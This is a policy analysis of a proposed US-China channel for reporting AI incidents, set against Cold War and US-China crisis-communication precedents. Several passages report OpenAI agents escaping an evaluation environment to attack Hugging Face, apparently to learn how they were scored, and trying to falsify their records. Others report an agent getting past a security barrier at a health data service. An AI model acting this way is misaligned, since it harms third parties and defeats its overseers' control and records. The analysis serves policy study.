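Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), which gives no figures. Détente may explain part of the fall. The agreement later faced harder tests. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight violations in just over two weeks, most involving a ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The American naval chief considered postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations*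 (2022). In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, its navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery ships.

The agreement did not stop dangerous behaviour in tense periods, but it gave officers a regular meeting where they could complain about it. In June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, American and Russian officers held their review in Naples during a run of close encounters. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) quotes the head of the US Navy as saying his side had used the meeting to tell the Russians that such behaviour was "just not helpful". No review took place in 2020, which the US Navy blamed on the pandemic rather than politics.

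Two things probably made this agreement easier to keep than one on AI would be. A captain can see how close the other ship is and photograph it, so the navies could argue from evidence. Both navies also faced the same danger, since a collision could kill sailors on both sides.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987, handle routine messages between governments. Governments can evidently share such a channel even if they have different reasons for wanting it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) write in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that Americans feared escalation through misunderstanding or the involvement of a third country, while Soviet leaders feared a direct conflict with a stronger United States.

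The American centre is a State Department watch room staffed day and night. It mostly handles notices required by treaties and other agreements, such as those about changes to nuclear forces and launches of ballistic missiles. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged 1,800 messages under two arms control agreements, according to FAS. In 1997, with more agreements and more countries involved, there were 15,000 notifications.

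This traffic depends on the treaties that require it. TIME reported that Russia used to send more than 1,000 messages a year, nearly all of them under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, only occasional notices of missile launches remained, although Russia kept its centre staffed. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) counts advance notice of launches among the most important tools left for reducing nuclear risk.

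The launch notices probably outlasted the rest because they protect the country that gives them, since other countries could mistake a missile test for an attack. The same reasoning should encourage a government to report a runaway AI agent before the victim finds it. But a government knows about its missile tests in advance, while it may learn of an AI incident only after the damage is done.

The centres have also begun to handle cyber incidents. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, lists "international cyber incidents" among the American centre's notifications. Washington and Moscow agreed in 2013 to use the link between the centres for such incidents. According to later press reports, the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Because that message was an accusation between governments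 that already distrusted each other, it is little evidence of whether Moscow would have believed an American report of an accident.

### When Beijing did not answer

The United States and China had two relevant arrangements by 2001. Their defence ministries had agreed in January 1998 to hold regular talks on military maritime safety, and in April 1998 the two countries had signed an agreement on a direct telephone link between their presidents.

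On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on China's Hainan island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to contact China's foreign ministry. "They weren't accepting any phone calls from us at that time", he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I*. Officials in Washington did not know whether the crew were safe, according to a diplomat's account in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). By the fourth day, senior American officials were still struggling to communicate with their Chinese counterparts.

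China held the 24 crew members for 11 days while the governments argued over who was to blame and whether the United States should apologise. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* lists the right to inspect the plane as another dispute.

Beijing may have been slow to answer because it did not yet know what to say. Mulvenon, in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, reports that most analysts believed the Chinese military controlled the information reaching the leadership, including whether the American crew had sent distress calls. If so, even an immediate answer from the foreign ministry would have relayed only the military's version. The same could happen after an AI incident if the people answering the phone depend on a company or an intelligence agency for their facts.

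The dispute had also begun before the collision. Song (2001), in *U.S. had complained over air 'bumper cars'*, quotes the American commander in the Pacific as saying that Chinese intercepts had become more aggressive over the previous months. Chinese officials objected to the flights themselves. The American plane had been monitoring Chinese military communications inside China's exclusive economic zone, according to the introduction to Tang (2009), *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, a memoir by China's foreign minister at the time. A hotline could not resolve the dispute, because Washington wanted safer intercepts while Beijing wanted fewer flights.

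In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link, which gave ministers and senior officers another way to talk but did not ensure that anyone would answer. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used hotlines to China, the phones had rung for hours in an empty room.

In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled calls between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and the maritime safety meetings that dated from 1998. It described the cancellations as countermeasures. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore all three, and the meetings resumed over the following year.

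The most direct refusal came in February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The telephone link played no part in keeping the crisis from spreading.

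Contacts have since improved. The two militaries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai and Hawaii in 2025, and their defence chiefs spoke by video that September and met in Malaysia on October 31. Afterwards the American side announced that the two countries had agreed on further channels to prevent conflict. Yet after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese government was still promising to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Relations have been fairly good throughout, so these contacts do not show whether China would answer in the next crisis.

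### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

The closest precedent for an agreement on AI incidents is the pledge Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015. It involved the same two countries and covered acts committed with software, which are hard to see and easy to deny. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) reproduces the text. The two presidents also promised to cooperate on requests to investigate cybercrime and to set up working groups and a hotline for problems with those requests.

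China made the 2015 pledge under pressure. In 2014 the United States indicted Chinese military officers for hacking, and China responded by suspending a working group on cyber issues. In 2015 the United States was preparing sanctions. Nine days before the pledge, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* concluded that the threat of sanctions seemed to have worked, but raised the possibility that China had only wanted to avoid sanctions and save the summit.

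The wording left both governments room to interpret it in their own favor. Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted that they had not defined the line between spying for profit and spying for national security, which each continued to regard as normal. A government could also deny that it had "knowingly" supported hackers who worked for it part of the time.

Unlike most promises of this kind, the pledge can be checked against some independent figures. FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, counted break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The following figures come from The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* and a Washington Post report in China Digital Times' *Chinese Hacking Activity Despite Continued Threats* (2016).

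| Time | Intrusions FireEye counted |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 |
| Shortly before the pledge | About two dozen |
| April 2016 | A handful |

Most of the decline came before the pledge. FireEye's monthly count of intrusions fell from 60 to 24 over the 31 months before September 2015, or by a little more than one each month. At that pace, it would have counted about 16 in April 2016. It counted far fewer, so the decline apparently steepened around the time of the pledge. These are small, rounded numbers, and the calculation can't separate the effect of the pledge from that of the threat of sanctions that came with it.

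The shift may also have had other causes. FireEye's own summary, which Strategic Study India (2016) reprinted, says that it coincided with Chinese political and military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and action by the US government. Xi was tightening his control of the military and may have wanted to stop officers from hacking for private profit. In that case, he pledged something he already intended to do.

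The hackers may also have become harder to detect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reported that a senior American law enforcement official thought the attacks had become fewer but more focused. Some groups had changed targets. The security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. But stealth and new targets would have to explain a very large drop, and Assistant Attorney General John Carlin, who had good reason to be suspicious, accepted that the volume had fallen.

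Whatever caused the improvement, it did not last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department indicted two Chinese hackers, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated the 2015 commitment. China denied this. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the promise had weakened along with the relationship. There is little public record of the hotline, and no sign that it settled the dispute. The pledge suggests that Beijing may change its behaviour for a time when it faces a specific penalty and outsiders can observe the result, but it is much weaker evidence that a hotline produces such a change.

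### Does Beijing use channels as leverage?

Many American critics argue that China offers to talk when it wants something and stops talking to punish Washington. The cancellations of 2014 and 2022 fit this description well. Beijing presented the 2022 cancellation as a penalty, and the talks resumed as part of a summit.

Washington has done similar things to Moscow. The US Navy considered postponing the 1980 review while the Carter administration was punishing the Soviet Union over Afghanistan, and in 2014 the United States suspended most military cooperation with Russia over Crimea. But Washington and Moscow usually kept the contacts each needed to avoid an accident, while Beijing cut maritime safety talks along with the rest.

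This may be because China thought it had less to lose. The encounters took place near its coast, and Chinese leaders may have expected the United States to worry more about a collision. A government can use a channel as leverage only if the other side wants it more. On AI, the two governments' interest in a channel may be more equal, since American agents can damage Chinese networks and Beijing would want to hear about it quickly. Critics are right to expect China to cancel meetings in a quarrel, but each government would lose more by abandoning a duty desk that gives it warnings it needs. Russia's continued launch notices suggest this, though Moscow and Washington had decades of practice before that test.

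Chinese officials object that a hotline encourages risky behaviour. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared it to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. They argue that American planes will fly closer to China if a call can prevent a collision from turning into a war. Economists call this moral hazard. The concern is reasonable, but nobody can measure how many flights Washington would have cancelled if it had been more afraid of an accident.

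The cases give little support, though, to the Chinese argument that a channel gives licence for risky conduct. Washington resumed surveillance flights within weeks of the 2001 collision, even though its calls had gone unanswered during the crisis. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, and military talks were suspended for over half of those two years. Poor communication evidently did not make either side cautious. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea also partly addresses the Chinese complaint, because it restricted the surveillance ships as well as the ships they followed. The complaint would be harder to make against a channel that came with limits on risky conduct, but the September texts on AI contain no such limits.

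## How would an AI incident channel work?

The two governments have not published a procedure for the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. Public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In his November 10 speech, Bessent said that the countries were setting up a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models.

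It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. CCTV News reported on October 5 that Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, said he understood it was already running. Five weeks later, Bessent still described it as something the governments were establishing. Rudd may have meant that officials had exchanged contact details.

### From the company to the government

Companies run most of the AI agents that could cause an incident, so a government will often not know about one until a company reports it. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the alert system would work.

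Both countries already have some reporting duties. In the United States, the main ones for frontier models come from state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In China, the internet regulator's 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents cover companies and agencies that run networks, and its 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public.

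| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury |
| New York | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Network operators | Incidents above a set level of severity | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others |
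| China, generative AI | Providers of public services | Illegal content that they discover | No fixed number of hours |

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An agent that copied files from a foreign ministry might meet neither test. California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government but does not have to.

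China's reporting deadlines for network operators are much shorter, but they mainly cover damage to the operator's own systems. It is unclear whether a Chinese company whose agent broke into an American hospital would have to tell anyone. Beijing would therefore probably hear within hours that a Chinese hospital's network was down, while Washington might wait two weeks to hear that an American agent had caused the outage. Beijing is most likely to suspect an attack during such a delay.

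### Which incidents should count?

American officials and outside experts have suggested at least four tests for when to send an alert. Triolo suggested alerts for unauthorised access by an AI agent, and Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested them for serious physical or economic harm. The proposal Bessent described in New York on September 20 covered incidents that could threaten national security, though he did not explain how the system would work. Tom's Hardware reported that one government might also inform the other when an autonomous system had done something that could be misread as an attack.

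These tests give different answers in the two best-known cases of 2026, the June intrusion into an Australian health data service and the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The table shows the answers as if the victims had been Chinese, and some are matters of judgment.

| Test | Health data service | AI platform |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Doubtful |
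| Threat to national security | Arguable, since the system belonged to a government | Doubtful |
| Could be misread as an attack | Yes | Yes |

Chan's test would produce few alerts, but it could leave out both cases, either of which might have caused a quarrel between rivals. Triolo's test would include both, along with many trivial cases, such as an agent getting past a newspaper's paywall. The last test fits the channel's purpose best, but the sender has to guess how the other government would interpret an event, and governments are often bad at that. A short list of networks might work better. The two sides could agree to report any unauthorised entry by an agent into the other's government, health, power or financial networks, whether or not it did damage.

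Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, instead divides incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two kinds need different messages, because a government can apologise for an accident but would mostly report a deliberate attack when criminals or a third country were responsible. However, the sender may not know the cause when it needs to send the first message. Some cases also fall between her categories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so people had told them to hack something, but not Hugging Face.

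The most developed Chinese proposal comes from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). The institute has ties to China's Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Liu argues that AI changes too fast to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous, according to Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어' 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), a South Korean report based on the South China Morning Post. He would replace abstract "red lines" with a system that adjusts the level of response as the risk changes.

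For that, the two countries would need a shared vocabulary that officials, companies and researchers all understand. Liu wants it to answer practical questions:

- How much can an AI system do on its own before its autonomy becomes dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour are security incidents?
- How high must the risk be before a developer slows or stops training?

A scale with levels can stay in use when models change, and it lets a government send a low-level notice without implying a crisis. A rival may also find a rough level easier to believe than an exact account of the damage. But the sender chooses the level. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident could rate it just below the point at which it had to call, and the other side could hardly prove that it had done so deliberately. The governments could limit this by requiring reports of incidents at a fixed list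 of places and using the levels to decide how to respond.

Liu's third question, about a common rule on when to stop training, goes well beyond an incident channel. Such a rule would restrict what companies can build, and neither government has agreed to anything like that. American negotiators could accept his first two questions and leave out the third.

Some of the vocabulary for a channel already exists. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has met 14 times, and each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns. After meeting Xi on November 19, Trump said it was good to have safety measures "at least on a minimal basis", but when a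 reporter asked what that would mean, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (2026).

### Who sends the alert, and what does it contain?

Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. On the American side, the obvious technical candidate is CAISI, the government's testing centre. The State Department's watch room already passes on notices about missiles and cyber incidents, so it has the round-the-clock staff that CAISI would need. In China, the internet regulator receives domestic incident reports, but the foreign ministry normally speaks to other governments, and a vice premier currently runs the AI talks. If each of these offices had to approve every message, an alert could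 take days.

Duty officers could send a first notice on their own authority, using wording both governments have approved in advance. More senior officials would handle anything involving blame, compensation or a threat. To decide when to go higher still, they would follow Sisson's rule that both leaders should hear quickly of a threat to nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

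The first notice could be short. It would need to give:

- the time of the activity, and the network addresses involved, so that the receiver can find the traces
- whether the sender thinks its own country's system was responsible, and how sure it is
- whether the activity has stopped
- a person to contact, and a time for the next message.

The first alert should leave out the cause, because nobody will know much about it in the first few hours, and an early theory that turns out to be wrong will look like a lie. Network addresses are more useful than the names of institutions. In the Australian case, CCTV News placed the intrusion at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, while OpenAI, according to EconoTimes, named the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. An official who received only the institute's name might have spent a day searching the wrong servers.

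The two governments also need to be able to ask questions through the channel. If a Chinese bank finds an intruder that behaves like an AI agent, Beijing should be able to ask Washington whether it knows anything about it. Public descriptions of such a channel mostly concern a government reporting on its own systems, but the victim may well notice an incident first.

### How can the receiver trust the message?

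The receiver first has to know that the message came from the other government. Digital signatures can provide most of this assurance. Each government would create a pair of linked keys, keep the private one on offline equipment and hand over the public one in person. The sender would sign an alert with its private key, and the receiver would check the signature with the sender's public key. If anyone changed a word on the way, the check would fail. A call back over a second line would protect against a stolen key.

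OpenAI emailed Australian officials about the health data intrusion, CCTV News reported. Email may be enough between a company and a friendly government, but a Chinese official who received such a message during a cyberattack would have to consider whether the attackers had written it.

A valid signature on a message does not prove that its contents are true. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither government has a clear way to convince the other that an intrusion by its AI agents is not a deliberate attack.

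Hashing, a simple cryptographic method, could give partial assurance without immediately exposing secrets. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Washington could include the hash of an agent's activity records in its first alert and keep the records themselves. If it later showed the records to Chinese investigators, they could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the records since the alert. Washington could also hash the records in small pieces and reveal only some of the pieces.

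This method would catch a government that rewrote the evidence after the first call, but it would not help if the agents had already falsified the records, as the agents at Hugging Face tried to do. Investigators would need copies of the records from a system the agents could not reach.

### What happens after the alert?

LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one, EconoTimes reported. Some steps are uncontroversial. The sender should shut down the agents and preserve the records. The receiver should acknowledge the message, look for damage and say whether the activity is continuing on its side.

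It is harder to decide whether the receiver should promise to delay retaliation. A promise never to retaliate after an alert would encourage false alerts. A promise to wait a few hours would be easier to accept, particularly if it depended on something the receiver could observe. Suppose Washington reports that an American agent is loose in a Chinese power company and says that the activity will end by noon. Chinese engineers can check whether it does. An attacker would be less willing than an honest caller to give up its access, so an intrusion that stops on time is some evidence of an accident, though weaker evidence if the intruder had already taken what it wanted.

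Tom's Hardware mentioned the possibility of joint responses. These could matter if an agent had copied itself to computers in several countries, because neither government could remove all the copies alone. But working together on a live incident would require sharing much more information than a notice contains.

### Protecting secrets

Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on protecting sensitive information. This is difficult because an alert can reveal a weakness in the victim's network, a flaw in widely used software, the abilities of an unreleased model, or how an intelligence agency found out about the incident. The software flaw may be the most dangerous to reveal. If an American AI agent got into a network through a flaw that nobody had fixed, the details would let China protect its own networks, but they would also let Chinese hackers use the flaw elsewhere.

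The governments can keep most of this out of the first message. The receiver needs to know where to look and what to disconnect, but not how the model works. Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Liu, on the Chinese side, similarly says that the countries need not share core technology or model parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

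The information needed to stop the damage from an AI agent's intrusion may not convince a rival government that nobody ordered it. To show that, Washington might have to disclose the agent's instructions and the plan of the test it was taking part in, which a company would regard as trade secrets. Officials could agree in advance to let a few named specialists from the other side read such records in a secure room without taking copies. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

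### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the closed environment of a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The incident's dates allow a rough test of the channel. They come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). The last column assumes the victim was a Chinese platform and everything else happened on the same dates.

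| Date | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents carried out the attack | Nothing, since OpenAI had not connected its agents to it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | If Beijing asked, only that officials were looking into it |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | That American agents were probably responsible and that OpenAI was containing them |
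| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports | A detailed account of what the agents did, and probably why |

The earliest useful alert would have gone out on July 20, nine days after the attack began, and only if OpenAI had told the government that day. State law would not have ensured a same-day report. Even if California's definition of a reportable incident covered the attack, which is doubtful because nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by July 23, but it was not yet in force.

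China would have known about the attack at least four days before the United States could explain it. Chinese investigators would have found several hundred coordinated intruders, some trying to cover their tracks, and might have traced them to American computers. This would have looked a lot like a state operation. An alert on July 20 could not have prevented China's initial suspicion, but it could have arrived before China decided how to respond.

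Explaining why the agents attacked took much longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) more than six weeks after the attack began. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored their work. A Chinese official who heard that explanation in July, without evidence, would have had trouble believing it.

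The delay was even longer in the Australian case. In June, a security barrier stopped an OpenAI agent that was collecting health data, but the agent found another way in. CCTV News reported that the agent obtained internal documents and tried to write to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. The company noticed the intrusion during a review in August, one to three months later, and notified Australia on September 10, after another 10 to 40 days.

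An incident channel can shorten only the second of those delays. Even with a perfect channel and immediate reporting by the company, an Australian official would have heard nothing before August. Better monitoring inside AI companies would probably make more alerts arrive earlier than a faster channel between governments would.

### False alarms, late alerts and wrong answers

A low threshold for sending alerts will produce false alarms. If nine out of ten alerts are harmless, duty officers may start to ignore them and miss the serious one. A high threshold avoids this but delays serious alerts until somebody has confirmed them. Alert levels help here too, because a government can mark an early notice as unconfirmed and withdraw it later. Both governments would have to treat withdrawals as normal. If Beijing complained every time Washington corrected itself, American officials would wait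 until they were certain, which could take weeks.

Strict deadlines can also cause late alerts. The American state deadlines start when a company discovers or confirms an incident, so a company that looks less carefully gets more time. Heavy penalties for a bad report would give companies more reason not to look. Regulators could counter this by requiring companies to monitor their agents and by treating prompt reports leniently, as aviation regulators often do with pilots who report their own mistakes.

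An admission can also be used as propaganda. The CCTV News programme of October 5 combined the Australian intrusion, the Hugging Face attack and an American military chatbot's error about a ship in a story about "AI doomsday" anxiety in the United States. It called the Australian intrusion the world's first case of an AI breaking into a government system on its own. American officials might reasonably worry that such programmes would exploit an official admission. Liu's proposal could increase that worry. He argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed to outsiders.

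But the programme used information that was already public. OpenAI apologised publicly to Australia on September 28, and American news organisations had investigated the military error. As long as American companies and newspapers keep publishing such cases, a private alert a few weeks earlier adds little embarrassment. The two governments could also agree to keep alerts confidential for a fixed period. Washington would probably send more alerts at first, because the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American AI agents. Both sides would have to avoid treating the number of alerts as a measure of danger, since a country that reports nothing may not be looking for incidents.

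The most damaging message might be an honest denial that turns out to be wrong. Suppose Beijing had asked about the attack on July 16, and American officials had checked with their own agencies and replied that the United States was not involved. Four days later they would have had to say that American AI agents were probably responsible, and Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt both messages. Until the companies had searched their own records, the safe reply would have been that, as far as officials knew, no government agency had ordered the attack, but that they could not yet speak for every AI system in the country.

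## Why do the two governments distrust each other on AI, and what can they discuss anyway?

Whether Beijing would forgive an honest mistake like that depends on what it already believes about Washington. Many Chinese officials suspect that the United States uses safety concerns to keep China behind in AI, while many American officials suspect that China uses talks to catch up. Both sides have evidence for their suspicions. The two governments can still safely discuss some subjects, mostly because neither would learn much that it could use against the other.

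### Why Beijing suspects a trap

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" on a capability as a trap. He had negotiated against them, but their reasoning is easy to follow.

Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some measure of ability and the best Chinese model scores 90. If both governments freeze development, China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If they instead ban any model that scores above 110, Chinese companies can catch up after American companies reach the limit. Liu Chong, the Chinese scholar who proposed a shared vocabulary of risk, is willing to discuss when developers should stop training, perhaps because American companies would probably have to stop first.

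China is behind the United States in money as well as chips. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the newspaper in May 2026 that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Chinese officials can also argue that the danger comes mainly from the United States, where companies are racing to build AGI. If China is not in that race, it seems to have little reason to accept limits meant to make the race safer.

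Export controls are the strongest basis for China's suspicion. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has since tightened the rules several times, although the Trump administration lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence. Washington says the controls protect national security, but Chinese officials see an attempt to hold back their whole economy, because a country that cannot buy the best chips will build weaker models for every purpose, including medicine.

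Bessent added to this impression on November 20, the day he described the presidents' agreement on military AI. He said American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. On this view, American superiority is a safety measure and any improvement in a Chinese model makes the world less safe, so China could not accept it without agreeing to stay behind.

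### The November rule

In mid-November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department closed a gap in the export controls that had let Chinese companies rent time on Nvidia's best chips in other countries' data centres, even though they could not buy the chips. American regulators had earlier advised that the rules did not cover such rentals because the data centre shipped nothing to its customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

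The new rule covers them indirectly. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also applies to much smaller projects.

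The rule also covers chips that are already installed. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers must ask Washington before renting large amounts of their computing capacity to a Chinese company. Overseas data centres that already serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to get licences, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

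Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in the United States.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying a country's laws outside its territory, and the rule does restrict what a Malaysian company may sell to a Chinese one. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the "important consensus"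 between the two presidents. Neither ministry named a specific promise that Washington had broken. The September sentences on AI do not mention chips, so China has a stronger case that the rule violates the spirit of the summit than that it violates the text.

Who wrote the rule matters more for the AI talks. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue. WilmerHale took the unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

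Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that Washington had issued the rule hastily, under domestic political pressure and amid "departmental power struggles".

If they are right, Beijing has another reason for distrust. China cannot secure lasting relief from chip restrictions by making a concession if a scandal in Washington can change American policy within days.

### The San Francisco Declaration

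On November 15 the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's announcement of the agreement, which is called the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to make technology supply chains more secure.

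The signatories promised to protect sensitive technology, including the materials and machines used to make it, and infrastructure such as ports, power systems and computer networks. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), they also agreed to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technology. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later.

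Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

The Pax Silica declaration falls short of a blockade. Guancha, a Chinese news site critical of the declaration, pointed out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that it contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. When the United States launched Pax Silica, it said it did not mean to isolate any one country. The group also looks less like a closed bloc because, almost immediately after Singapore signed, the United States put it on the list of places where exporters need a licence.

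China has also been gathering partners, including 28 at the Shanghai conference in July. But those partners cannot supply the most advanced chips, and Pax Silica countries make or control much of what goes into those chips. Chinese planners have to consider what Pax Silica might do later as well as what it has signed so far.

### What Washington fears from the talks

American sceptics see three ways in which China could profit from talking even if nothing is agreed.

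The first is relief from export controls. In Geneva the Chinese delegation brought up chips. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and gets easier terms. It cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations with Obama as cases where Washington later decided that American companies had lost out.

Another fear is that Chinese officials would use the meetings to gather information. A serious discussion of dangerous models would show what American companies can build and which dangers worry them most. China's delegation in 2024 included the ministry that makes industrial policy, and Liu's institute has ties to the intelligence service. The allegations about Huang increased this fear, although Bessent said the presidents did not discuss them in Shenzhen.

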